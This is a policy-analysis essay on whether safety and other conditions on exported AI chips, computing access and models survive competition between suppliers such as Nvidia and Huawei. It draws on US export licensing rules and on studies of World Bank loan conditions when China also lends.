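# Can safety conditions on exported AI survive competition among suppliers?

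## What exported AI is and what conditions come with it

Companies sell artificial intelligence abroad as chips for training and running AI models, as computing time on those chips, and as the models themselves. Many of these sales carry conditions, some of them meant to keep AI safe. A condition is a requirement beyond price that a supplier attaches to a sale, loan or service. If the buyer breaches it, the supplier can refuse or suspend supply, or penalise the buyer. A buyer might have to keep chips away from an army, guard the building that houses them, or report who uses them. Since such requirements burden the buyer, a rival that offers a similar product without them has an advantage.

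Egypt had two potential suppliers of AI data centres in August 2026. Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, bid to build centres for the Egyptian government. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, put the offer at 2,008 chips, roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, with a twelve-month build. The centres were for military, surveillance and other government work, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026). The US State Department tried to put together a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. By mid-September Egypt had announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre on Nvidia technology, as Lee (2026) reported in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. US export law applies to American chips, and Huawei has no reason to enforce that law on a customer. But press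 coverage focused more on chips, dates and diplomacy than on terms, so the episode is evidence that Egypt had an alternative, not that Huawei offered looser terms. It is also unclear from the Nvidia announcement what happened to Huawei's bid.

### The four forms of export

The value of a condition depends heavily on what the supplier can still do after delivery, which varies considerably with the form of the export.

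A chip works for whoever holds it. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) judged US licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China hard to audit or enforce once the chips arrive, because a buyer can redirect the hardware and shell companies can hide who really benefits. The supplier can still refuse the next order. Nvidia has also developed software that indicates which country some of its newest chips are running in, though the software cannot switch a chip off. US law also still applies to the chip abroad. Under a rule of November 2026, a data centre that changes its customers after delivery may need a new licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But this legal requirement has no effect until somebody notices the change.

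Remote access means using chips in a data centre over a network, without the chips changing hands. Cloud companies already meter usage for billing, and Tang and Tran note that they can in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. It is harder for them to know who the customer is and what the customer is doing, because intermediaries can rent on behalf of a barred company and a user can split a large job across many small rentals. Members of the institute's working group estimated that if a sensitive job could run across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the job size regulators want to catch.

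A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download that file, and the developer then has no technical control over how it is used. The user can copy the file, run it offline, or retrain it until its safeguards are gone. The licence terms still apply as a contract, but the developer can enforce them only if it learns of a breach and finds a court willing to act.

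The weights of a hosted model stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the customer sends requests and receives answers. The supplier can screen requests, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. Hosted access therefore gives suppliers the most power to enforce conditions, which also makes it the riskiest form for buyers. A ministry that builds its services on a hosted model can lose them over a dispute unrelated to how it used the model.

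### How a US export licence works

Governments attach most of their conditions through export licences, which are permissions for particular exports. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it the power to set conditions on these licences, as Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's technical specifications, the destination, the user and the use. The exporter applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies under a published review policy. The policy may call for a "presumption of denial", meaning that the agencies will probably refuse the application, or "case-by-case" review, in which they weigh it on its facts.

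The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter supplies nine certifications. An application without them still faces presumed denial. Many of the certifications concern the conduct of the buyer and the buyer's own customers, so an American exporter must vouch for a foreign company's behaviour. If that company breaks its word, the US government's main recourse against it is to cut off later supplies, for example by placing it on the Entity List, an export blacklist.

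### Six kinds of condition

An anti-diversion condition is meant to stop goods or computing power from reaching a barred third party. The H200 rule, for example, requires the exporter to give BIS a list of all intended remote users who are in, or whose parent company is based in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power loses customers under such a condition, and a foreign government gets a list of its clients. The condition mostly protects the supplier's country and anyone who might face the barred party's army.

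Security conditions cover model weights and facilities. Under the same rule, the exporter must describe the physical security of the site that receives the chips. A buyer that runs a cloud service must also promise not to pass on weights trained on those chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. A careful operator would pay for many of the guards and access systems anyway, because they also protect its own property. The clause on weights is harder to accept, because it limits what the buyer may do with a model it trained itself.

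Use restrictions limit what the buyer may do with the product. For example, an exporter of H200s must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The burden depends entirely on the buyer's plans. This restriction takes nothing from a bank, but it removes the whole value of the purchase for a defence ministry. Use restrictions protect the people on whom the buyer might otherwise use the technology, who may include the buyer's own citizens.

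Some suppliers go further and require safeguards, which are protective mechanisms the buyer must keep running. For a model, this could be a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen. A narrower example comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor later withdrew. The rule offered large chip allowances to approved foreign data centres. According to Burga, one requirement for approval was that applicants could verify that their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals between the chips and a known server. Such a mechanism requires engineering work from the buyer and reduces its control over its own machines. Whom the mechanism protects depends on what it guards against. A location check, for example, guards against smuggling but does not prevent harmful use inside the approved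 data centre.

Audit and reporting conditions make it possible to check whether the other conditions are being met. Before an H200 shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample and confirm the chips' specifications. The rule relies mainly on written assurances about the buyer's conduct, although BIS may verify them by "any methods it deems appropriate". More intrusive reporting burdens buyers. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, listed willingness to disclose trade secrets to the US government among the things a foreign data centre had to weigh before seeking approval. Tang and Tran add that customer checks and compliance demands raise a country's fears of espionage and can push it to develop its own computing power. Checking too closely may therefore make a buyer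 independent of its supplier sooner.

The last kind is political alignment, where the supplier wants the buyer to take its side against a rival. In its 2024 deal with Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The buyer pays for replacements and loses a trading partner, along with some bargaining power, since the supplier it drops is the one most likely to make an offer without conditions. Most of the benefit goes to the supplier's government and to the supplier, which gains market share.

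### Who imposes which conditions

Most of the conditions that governments set concern diversion and security. Of the nine certifications in the H200 rule, three protect American supply and cap the volume sold to China. Four cover who will use the chips and for what, and most of their detail is about keeping out barred parties. One covers physical security, and one covers the laboratory test. None requires anyone to check for dangerous abilities in the models the buyer trains, or to put safeguards on those models.

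The controls that apply elsewhere lean the same way as the rule for sales to China, where Washington's worry about the Chinese military might exaggerate the tilt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, targets data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, as well as five countries with a high risk of diversion. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI", the term for artificial intelligence in US government documents since Executive Order 14434.) The scheme now leaves out models almost entirely. Morrison Foerster report that the AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, and that the November rule deleted it.

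Restrictions on everyday use come mainly from companies. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage policies that forbid customers from using their models to build weapons or commit fraud, and customers accept these policies when they open an account. The policies cover conduct that no chip licence mentions. The developer sets them using its own commercial judgement and can rewrite them without any change in the law.

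### Two hard cases

A safety condition is a condition meant to prevent harm from the AI or its misuse. It can be a use restriction, a required safeguard, an audit, or a requirement to protect model weights and facilities. Because the definition depends on a condition's purpose, some clauses are hard to classify.

An American developer might ban Huawei equipment from a foreign data centre because it fears the equipment could leak the weights of a model installed there. Such a ban is a safety condition because it protects the facility. If the aim is to deny Huawei a customer, the ban is political alignment. Suppliers rarely have only one motive, so a ban's scope is better evidence of its purpose than the stated reason. A ban meant for security would cover the data centre and the networks connected to it, but not Huawei chips at a separate site.

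In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere could violate US export rules, even where no American model or chip is involved. Malaysia was still leaning towards the chip in September 2026 for a national AI project worth about $494 million, though it had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The warning is not strictly a condition, because it isn't attached to a sale. But a supplier that made a sale depend on obeying it would be demanding alignment with Washington, not safety.

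A rule that cloud companies identify their customers is harder to classify, because the same passport check can expose both a front for a barred company and a would-be bomb-maker. The classification depends on why the company must turn customers away. The rule is an anti-diversion condition if the company only has to compare names with a list of barred parties, but it is partly a safety condition if the company must also ask what customers intend to do and refuse dangerous purposes. The identity checks in the H200 rule are mixed, because they must keep out both barred users and barred uses, including chemical and biological weapons. Checking a list of names is far easier than checking intentions, so the anti-diversion half is likely to get most of the effort.

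A government has its own strategic reasons to keep an anti-diversion condition even when that means losing a sale, but it may care less about a safeguard that mainly protects people in the buyer's country. Counting the two together could therefore make safety conditions look more durable than they are.

### Why foreign aid is the closest parallel

Conditional AI exports are too recent to have much of a record, but foreign aid closely resembles them in the ways that matter here. In both cases, a government needs something that a few suppliers control, one supplier wants more than money in return, and another may not. Economists and political scientists have for decades studied conditionality, the practice of making aid or loans depend on the recipient's policies. In the later part of that period, China became a large lender whose policy terms differed from those of Western lenders.

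The differences between loans and AI exports limit what carries over from one to the other, and the most important is timing. A lender can pay out a loan in instalments and withhold the next one if the borrower breaks its promises, but a seller cannot withhold a chip it has already delivered. Hosted models and remote access are more like the loan, because the supplier renews the service every day and can stop. Downloaded weights are like a loan paid out in full at the start, with no repayment due. A chip sale lies in between if the buyer expects to need more chips, because the seller can refuse the next order, which gives it some of the lender's leverage.

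Unlike money, chips also vary in quality by supplier. Huawei's still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, as Stan notes, so a buyer who leaves Nvidia over a condition gets a worse product. As long as that gap lasts, it should make conditions on AI easier to keep than conditions on loans. But commercial incentives make them harder to keep, because a chip company that loses a sale loses revenue, whereas an aid agency that refuses a loan keeps its money. The chip company therefore has good reason to lobby the government that wrote the condition.

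## The argument that competition removes conditions

The argument that rival suppliers will strip conditions from AI exports rests on four premises:

1. A rival offers something close enough in quality, price and volume.
2. The condition costs the buyer more than the advantage that the conditioned offer still has.
3. The supplier would rather sell without the condition than not sell at all.
4. Suppliers cannot bind one another to keep the condition.

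If all four hold, the supplier drops the condition, softens it, or leaves it in the contract unenforced. Politicians and officials usually make the argument in a shorter form. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that withholding chips from the Gulf states would drive them towards China, according to Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025). But refusing chips altogether burdens a buyer far more than most conditions do. A country that cannot get American chips may well settle for Chinese ones, but the same country might accept an audit to get the better American chips.

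### What a buyer will accept

A buyer's bargaining power depends on its outside option, the best it could do by buying from someone else or producing the good itself. Economists who study how states use trade as leverage start from this idea, as *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) notes. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) express it as the constraint that a target gives in to a demand only if complying leaves it no worse off than losing access would.

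For a buyer with two offers, the constraint is simple arithmetic. Let V and P be the value and price of the offer that carries the condition, and v and p the value and price of the rival's offer. The buyer accepts a condition that costs it c only if

c ≤ (V − P) − (v − p)

A buyer will accept a supplier's conditions only if they cost it less than the extra it gains by choosing that supplier over a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supplier's chips are worth 100 to a buyer and are priced at 70, while a rival's are worth 75 and priced at 55. The buyer gains 30 from the first offer and 20 from the second, a difference of 10. It would therefore accept an audit from the first supplier that costs it 8, but not one that costs it 12.

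| Case | Gain from the conditioned offer | Gain from the rival offer | Room for conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − 70 = 30 | 75 − 55 = 20 | 10 |
| Rival can deliver only a fifth of the volume | 30 | 20 ÷ 5 = 4 | 26 |
| Rival's product improves | 30 | 85 − 55 = 30 | 0 |
| Rival's government pays 8 of the price | 30 | 75 − 47 = 28 | 2 |
| Supplier's government pays 8 of the price | 100 − 62 = 38 | 20 | 18 |

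The figure of 26 holds only if a fifth of the chips brings a fifth of the benefit. But a buyer would put its first chips to their most valuable use. If a fifth of the chips brought two fifths of the benefit, the rival offer would be worth 8 and the room would be 22. Clayton and colleagues find a similar effect for whole economies. In their model, a supplier loses a lot of power when its share of an input falls from 95 to 85 percent, because those ten points give a medium-sized country a workable alternative.

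A buyer will accept only a limited total burden from a supplier's conditions. If the supplier also wants the buyer to remove a rival's equipment, and this imposes a burden of 7, only 3 of the original 10 is left for safety conditions. Demands for political alignment can therefore crowd out safety conditions even when the rival's offer has not changed.

A subsidy makes room for conditions, but the rival supplier's government can match it. If both governments pay 8, the room goes back to 10 and the buyer keeps the money. A supplier can also fund a discount from its own margin. Suppose its chips cost 50 to make and sell for 70, earning it 20. To keep a condition that costs the buyer 18, it has to cut the price to 62 and earn only 12. The discount makes sense only if the condition is worth at least 8 to whoever pays for it. Here the chip company would pay, but most of the benefit would go to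 its government or to people in the buyer's country. Unless the government covers the difference, the company will prefer to drop the condition.

### How close the rival has to come

China's limited chip supply has been the best reason to doubt that buyers have a real alternative. In a survey of the policy debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs and was therefore unlikely to export many. Huawei's bid in Egypt shows that China now offers some chips abroad, but the offer was small by industry standards.

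But a rival may not need to match the best chips. The same survey pointed out that running a trained model may take fewer cutting-edge chips than training one, so a Chinese data centre could satisfy a government that mainly wants to use AI. The gap is also narrower for models than for chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supplier of models should therefore expect less room to impose conditions than a supplier of chips.

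A rival's offer can put pressure on a supplier's terms even if no customer accepts it. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, described how Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh while American cloud companies faced extra reviews under a Biden-era executive order. There was no documented wave of customers moving to Huawei, but some customers treated Chinese platforms as the practical first choice for urgent projects, and procurement teams used the threat of delay as leverage in talks with American companies. Market shares alone would therefore understate this pressure.

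Conditions can also improve buyers' alternatives over time. Clayton and colleagues argue that countries that expect a supplier to make demands will subsidise alternatives at home, even though each of them loses some of the benefits of a shared system. A dominant supplier can do better by committing in advance to limit its demands, since buyers then have less reason to develop alternatives. This suggests that a short, fixed list of safety conditions would last longer than a power to add new ones at will. The result is theoretical and depends on buyers believing the commitment.

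### Foreign availability, the legal version

US export law has a formal test for whether a rival is close enough. Foreign availability exists when buyers can get a comparable item abroad in sufficient quantity and quality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out four criteria:

- The item is available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
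- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a list of "controlled countries" that includes China and Russia, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- The quality is comparable in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

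Price is not among the listed characteristics, although an expensive substitute gives a buyer little bargaining power. When the destination is not a controlled country, an item ordinarily does not count as available if buyers can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. An allied supplier that applies the same rule is therefore not legally a competitor.

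An exporter starts the process by submitting evidence, which can be as simple as a foreign manufacturer's catalogue. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. A finding of foreign availability requires the Secretary to lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse it or the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides the finding must pursue negotiations with the foreign source's government to end the availability.

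Competition softened an export control on plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. SEMI, the industry association for semiconductor equipment, argued that China already had enough comparable machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened an assessment in September 2014 and agreed in its *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015). It also prepared a proposal for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In May 2015, the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers, but a restriction on military buyers remained.

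The test is of limited use to a company that objects to a licence condition. It covers only controls imposed for national security, and its main procedures deal with denied licences and whole controls. An exporter that objects to one clause in its licence would have to challenge the underlying control. Congress has also softened its language. An earlier provision of the U.S. Code barred the President from controlling goods "available without restriction" abroad in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, unless dropping the control would do harm. In the current Code, Congress states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective, and that multilateral controls work best.

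### What the condition really costs

Some safety conditions add very little burden, such as guarding a site that the buyer would guard anyway, and these can survive even when a supplier has almost no room to impose conditions. Abiri goes further and denies that safeguards are a competitive burden at all. He writes that companies report that well-designed governance frameworks streamline their work, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. But he is writing about domestic regulation, which applies to every firm in the market, and much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules. An export condition applies only to one supplier's customers, who can compare that supplier's offer with one that lacks the condition.

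A better reason to doubt the premise is that a condition can cost the buyer little and still be worth a lot to the supplier. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger make this point in a paper on whether a powerful state should put pressure on foreign companies or on their governments. A company weighs only its private cost, so the state can obtain something it values highly in return for a small sacrifice by the company. For example, a cloud operator may not mind checking its customers' names, while the supplier's government would pay a lot to keep a hostile army from using the machines. A supplier can keep such a condition even when competition leaves little room for demands, and if the buyer still objects, the condition is worth offering a discount to keep.

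A leader's willingness to make a concession also depends on whom it hurts. In *A Political Economy of Aid*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model a leader who trades policy concessions for aid and has to keep a coalition of supporters content. A leader who depends on a small coalition can compensate its members privately, which makes it easier to grant concessions, even ones that hurt the country's citizens. A leader who needs broad support finds it harder to compensate supporters for an unpopular concession.

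For AI, this means an autocrat might accept burdensome conditions more readily than an elected government would, unless a condition takes away something the ruler personally wants. A ban on using AI to track dissidents may burden the ruler heavily without burdening citizens at all, so it could be the first condition that competition removes.

### Whether the supplier would rather sell

A government that fears what a buyer will do with its technology may prefer to lose the sale. Refusing can reduce harm even if a rival steps in, because the rival's product may be less dangerous, so the usual reply that refusal achieves nothing is only partly true. Suppose that a sale without conditions earns the supplier 20 but causes harm that it values at 36, while the rival's weaker product would cause harm of 12. Selling leaves the supplier at −16 and refusing leaves it at −12, so it refuses. The choice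 depends on whether the extra harm from its own product, here 24, exceeds the 20 it would earn.

If the rival's product improves until it would cause harm of 27, the extra harm is only 9, and the supplier sells. A better rival therefore leaves less room for a condition and gives the supplier less reason to hold out when the buyer refuses it.

Some governments also want the sale for reasons other than profit. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists several American objectives in the Gulf AI agreements. They include building the region's infrastructure on American instead of Chinese technology, opening markets for American chips and cloud services, and attracting Gulf investment. Washington would lose all of these along with the revenue if it lost such a deal, so it has more reason to give way on terms than a purely commercial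 seller.

A supplier's other customers, however, give it a reason to keep a condition. If it waives the condition once, every later buyer will ask for the same. If ten buyers have accepted a condition and an eleventh refuses, a supplier that exempts the eleventh could have to exempt the other ten too. Whether this risk deters the supplier depends largely on whether the other buyers find out, and contract terms in this business are often secret.

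### Binding the rival, or weakening it

Suppliers have sometimes bound one another through agreements such as no-undercut rules. Under these rules, if one member has refused to supply something, the others agree to consult that member before supplying it themselves. Such cooperation is hard to sustain. *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* uses a formal model of donors who react to one another's aid to explain, among other things, why efforts to get donors to cooperate keep disappointing.

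A supplier that cannot get its rival to agree can try to make the rival's offer worse. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this strategy with two large powers, labelled the United States and China. Each first decides how freely to sell inputs, such as advanced chips, to the other. Each then threatens to cut off its technology to countries that buy from both unless they make a payment or political concession, or change where they buy.

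The result depends on how closely the two technologies substitute for each other. If they serve separate purposes, a country that loses one is hurt just as much whether or not it has the other, and the two powers have little reason to weaken each other. If they are close substitutes, each power restricts sales to its rival and accepts the lost profit, because a weaker rival leaves other countries with a worse alternative. In the earlier example, export controls that limited the value of the rival's product to 65 would increase the room for conditions from 10 to 20.

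In the model, countries in the middle can also gain from the rivalry, because when each power demands that a country buy less from the other, the demands partly cancel out. Safety conditions fit this pattern less well, since no supplier demands that a buyer remove its safeguards, and a rival just doesn't ask for them. Another limitation is that each power takes the other's terms as given when it makes its own offer, so the model cannot show two suppliers cutting their conditions in direct response to each other.

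### Threats after delivery

A supplier has to get the buyer to agree to a condition and then enforce it if the buyer breaks it. The supplier's threat to cut the buyer off is believable only if the supplier would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the breach.

Competition changes this calculation even if the contract stays the same. For example, a customer's breach of a use restriction on a hosted model might cost the supplier 5. If the customer has nowhere else to go, suspending the account might cost the supplier 3 in lost fees before the customer complies and returns, so the supplier suspends it. If a rival is ready to take over, a suspended customer would leave for good and the supplier would lose 12, so it overlooks the breach. It would still act if it thought that tolerance would encourage another 10 worth of breaches by other customers, since ignoring the first one would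 then cost 15 in all.

A buyer that foresees this will sign almost anything, because a condition that nobody enforces places almost no burden on it. Such a condition can stay in a contract however little room competition leaves. Counting the conditions in contracts can therefore make them seem to have survived when competition has made them ineffective.

*Company interests and foreign aid policy* (Villanger, 2004) formally models how enforcement can fail when there are two donors. Each donor promises aid to the same country on certain conditions, and each has a home company that wants part of a construction contract there. The country first decides whether to meet the conditions, and then the donors decide whether to pay. Next, each company chooses whether to place some new business at home or abroad. Finally, the country awards the contract. It splits the work equally unless exactly one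 company both kept its new business at home and has a donor that withheld aid, in which case it excludes that company.

Villanger solves the game from the end backwards. A company whose donor government has refused to pay would rather punish it by moving new business abroad than lose the contract. The donor, which by assumption cares more about that business than about its conditions, expects this and pays. The country expects the payment and meets none of the conditions. When Villanger removes the link through the companies, the donors withhold aid from a country that breaks its promises, and the country complies.

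Competition in this model works through the companies, each of which fears that the other will take its share of the contract. The donors never bid against each other by offering easier terms. *Company Influence on Foreign Aid Disbursement* (Villanger, 2004) describes a related model in which a single donor faces the same kind of pressure, because the recipient can reserve a contract for a company that lobbies to keep the aid flowing. So a donor's threat can lose its force even without a rival donor.

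The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that the donor puts its company's interests first. Villanger shows what follows from that preference but does not show how common it is. In AI exports the pressure could be more direct, because a buyer of chips can threaten to cancel its next order from the company, without needing a separate construction contract as leverage.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

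If conditions weaken after a rival arrives, competition may have removed them, but several different things can look like that from the outside.

In a race to the bottom, suppliers relax their conditions in response to one another until few or none remain. Evidence of such a race would be one supplier relaxing a term, another following, and the first relaxing again. A supplier that cuts its conditions once, to match a rival that never had any, is responding to competition but is not in a race to the bottom.

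Leakage occurs when business moves from suppliers bound by the rule to suppliers outside it. The rule and the contracts stay the same but cover less of the market. Reading only the contracts would miss this change, just as looking only at sales would miss a race in which suppliers all weaken their conditions and keep their market shares.

Buyers may also sort themselves between suppliers. If the supplier of the better chip bans military use, a bank still buys that chip, while a defence ministry buys from a rival without the ban. This can happen without any supplier changing its terms or any customer switching, because each buyer may choose at its first purchase. Compliance with the condition is then high, because the buyers who accept it never meant to do what it forbids. The condition's effect on safety depends on how much worse the rival's product is for the buyers who chose it.

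Finally, a supplier may waive a condition for strategic gain, such as a military base, an investment or a vote at the United Nations, and might do so even if it had no competitors. One sign of this is that waivers go to the buyers who matter most to the supplier, whether or not they have another offer.

Strategic waivers are hard to separate from competition when a buyer is important because a rival wants it too. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, allows for this in lending. He suggests that if a borrower is strategically important to both a new lender and an influential shareholder of the World Bank, the two could compete by loosening conditions. But he also notes that when a borrower takes loans from both the Bank and a new lender for different projects, the Bank may ask for stricter reforms because it worries about the additional debt. A rival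 AI supplier could also lead to stricter conditions if, for example, its equipment made a shared data centre less secure and the first supplier demanded more protection in response.

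## Do lenders write fewer conditions when China also lends?

The World Bank lends to the governments of developing countries. China, a large rival lender, rarely requires the policy reforms that the World Bank does, although it often requires borrowers to hire Chinese companies or pledge oil or minerals as security. The World Bank's database of loan conditions goes back to 1980, so researchers can check whether the Bank sets fewer conditions for a borrower that also receives Chinese money.

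A lender worried about the added debt from Chinese loans may instead become stricter. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals-for-infrastructure deal with Chinese companies, worth at least 90 percent of the country's annual output. Hernandez recounts that the country would have lost large-scale debt relief from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Western donors if it had signed. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining collateral, so in this case the older lenders' conditions changed the Chinese deal.

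### The estimate for Africa

Hernandez tested which reaction is more common, using data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. For each country and year, he calculated the average number of conditions per World Bank loan and related it to the aid China had promised the year before. His model compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affect all countries in a given year. It also controls for things like foreign debt, growth and how often the country votes with the United States at the United Nations. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports and start only in 2000, so the tests that include China use only 87 to 140 country-years.

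| Version of the test | Country-years | Estimate per log-point of Chinese aid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| China alone, all controls | 126 | −0.153 | 0.02 |
| China alone, significant controls only | 140 | −0.101 | 0.20 |
| China and three Arab donors, all controls | 87 | −0.150 | 0.07 |
| China and three Arab donors, significant controls only | 97 | −0.157 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if Chinese aid had no effect. The estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standards in the second row, where Hernandez keeps only the control variables that were significant. It is significant again when he adds aid from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But in those versions more Kuwaiti aid is associated with more conditions, and the two effects roughly cancel out for a country that receives aid from both China and Kuwait.

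The other results give mixed support to competition as the explanation. After 2000, more aid from France or Britain was associated with more World Bank conditions. Both governments are influential shareholders of the Bank and are unlikely to underbid it, so their effect should differ from China's if competition explains the pattern. However, Hernandez expected the largest reductions in middle-income countries, which have more bargaining power, but found the Chinese effect only in low-income ones. He suggests that China's particular interest in poorer countries gave them more options than their income would imply.

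### How large the effect is

The working paper interprets the first row of the table as 16 percent fewer conditions for each log-point increase in Chinese aid. A log-point is an increase of one in the natural logarithm, which means multiplying the amount by about 2.7, for example from $10 million to $27 million. Hernandez's 2017 published abstract instead gives 15 percent for every percentage-point increase, but a percentage point has no clear meaning for an amount in dollars. If it means a one percent increase, the published effect is impossibly large, because doubling Chinese aid takes about 70 successive one percent increases, and cutting conditions by 15 percent 70 times would leave practically none.

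Even 16 percent per log-point is probably far too high. The tables label the estimates as marginal effects, which in this kind of model normally means changes in the number of conditions. Hernandez converts them to percentages with a formula meant for a different kind of coefficient. Using the same formula, he reports that one percent more French aid brings 219 percent more conditions. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, also reads the published coefficient as a change of 0.15 conditions.

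On that reading, each log-point increase in Chinese aid removes 0.15 of a condition from an average of 16.3, or about one percent. Ten times as much aid would remove about a third of a condition. Going from no Chinese aid to $47 million a year, the average that low-income African countries received from China, would remove 2.7 conditions if the effect were the same at every level. That last figure is fragile because it depends on whether the model measures aid in dollars or in millions of dollars. But it suggests that if Chinese aid affects conditions, whether a country receives any matters more than how much it receives.

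### Conditions rose and fell for other reasons

The average World Bank loan to an African country carried 6.5 conditions in 1980, 36.5 in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013. The rise came with structural adjustment loans, which the Bank gave to countries in economic crisis in return for wide-ranging reforms. The average stayed at 20 or more in almost every year until 2007 and then fell sharply. The Bank replaced structural adjustment loans with a different kind of policy loan in 2005, and in 2012 it lowered its target from twelve conditions per loan to eight (Winter, Cormier and colleagues, 2025, *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*).

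Chinese lending grew over the same years as the number of conditions fell, so a simple comparison over time would confuse the effect of the Bank's own reforms with the effect of Chinese lending. Hernandez partly addresses this by removing changes that affect all borrowers in the same proportion. But a common target affects borrowers unequally. A target of eight conditions cuts a list of 20 by more than half but leaves a list of eight unchanged. If China happened to expand in countries with long lists, the estimated effect of Chinese aid would still include some of the effect of the reforms.

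The bias could also be in the opposite direction, understating China's effect. Winter and colleagues suggest that competition from China may have been one reason for the lower target, alongside complaints about slow loan preparation and overloaded governments. If the Bank responded to China by asking less of every borrower, a comparison between borrowers would miss most of the response.

The database also has no conditions for Angola, where competition may have been strongest. Angola turned down a reform programme and accepted a $2 billion Chinese loan secured on oil. A country that stops borrowing from the Bank has no new Bank conditions to count. One that continues may take only the Bank loans with light conditions and use Chinese money for the rest, which lowers its average even if the Bank has conceded nothing. The number of conditions per loan therefore reflects both the Bank's concessions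 and the borrower's choices.

### Beyond Africa

Maroof extended the test to 132 countries between 2001 and 2014 and separated prior actions from benchmarks, which earlier counts had combined. Prior actions are steps that the borrower must take before the Bank's board approves the loan. In 2002, for instance, Peru agreed to privatise its electricity generation company. Benchmarks only mark progress, and a borrower that misses one still gets the money. Lesotho's agreement in 2001 to publish a monthly budget report was a benchmark. A borrower with another offer has good reason to bargain over prior actions but little reason to bargain over benchmarks.

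In Africa, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of Chinese finance was associated with 0.06 fewer prior actions per loan. (Maroof describes this as a one percent increase, but the model uses the logarithm of aid.) The average loan in the worldwide sample had 12.8 prior actions, so this effect is even smaller than the earlier one. The association came from China's concessional aid. Chinese lending on terms closer to the market made no detectable difference, which makes sense if a borrower gains less from an expensive alternative. The effect across all 132 countries was not significant.

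Maroof concludes that the finding is limited to Africa, but one of the paper's own tests weakens even that conclusion. When a single model covers all regions and lets the effect of Chinese money differ between them, the estimate for Africa is practically zero, and no other region differs from it significantly. The evidence for an African effect therefore rests on a separate sample of 121 country-years. As predicted, benchmarks in Africa did not change significantly, but with only 62 observations the test could easily have missed a change. Maroof also tried and failed to replicate the original study exactly.

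*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan, 2020) examined the World Bank's policy loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and found that countries received fewer conditions when they voted more closely than usual with the United States at the UN. Interviews with the Bank's leaders and staff gave no sign that American officials intervened to change the terms. Clark and Dolan argue that staff design easier programmes for countries friendly to the United States, either to please it as the Bank's largest shareholder or because they share its outlook. According to McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency*, Clark and Dolan also found that China's bilateral aid did not affect how strict the Bank's conditions were.

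### Which conditions a borrower resists

McLean argues that an authoritarian government will fight hardest against loan conditions that threaten its hold on power, such as independent courts or public accounts of its spending, and that it needs a believable alternative lender to succeed. Pakistan could point to 280 Chinese projects and a UN voting record close to China's. Argentina had no approved Chinese projects until 2007, and its votes were much further from China's, so a threat to turn to Beijing would have been less believable.

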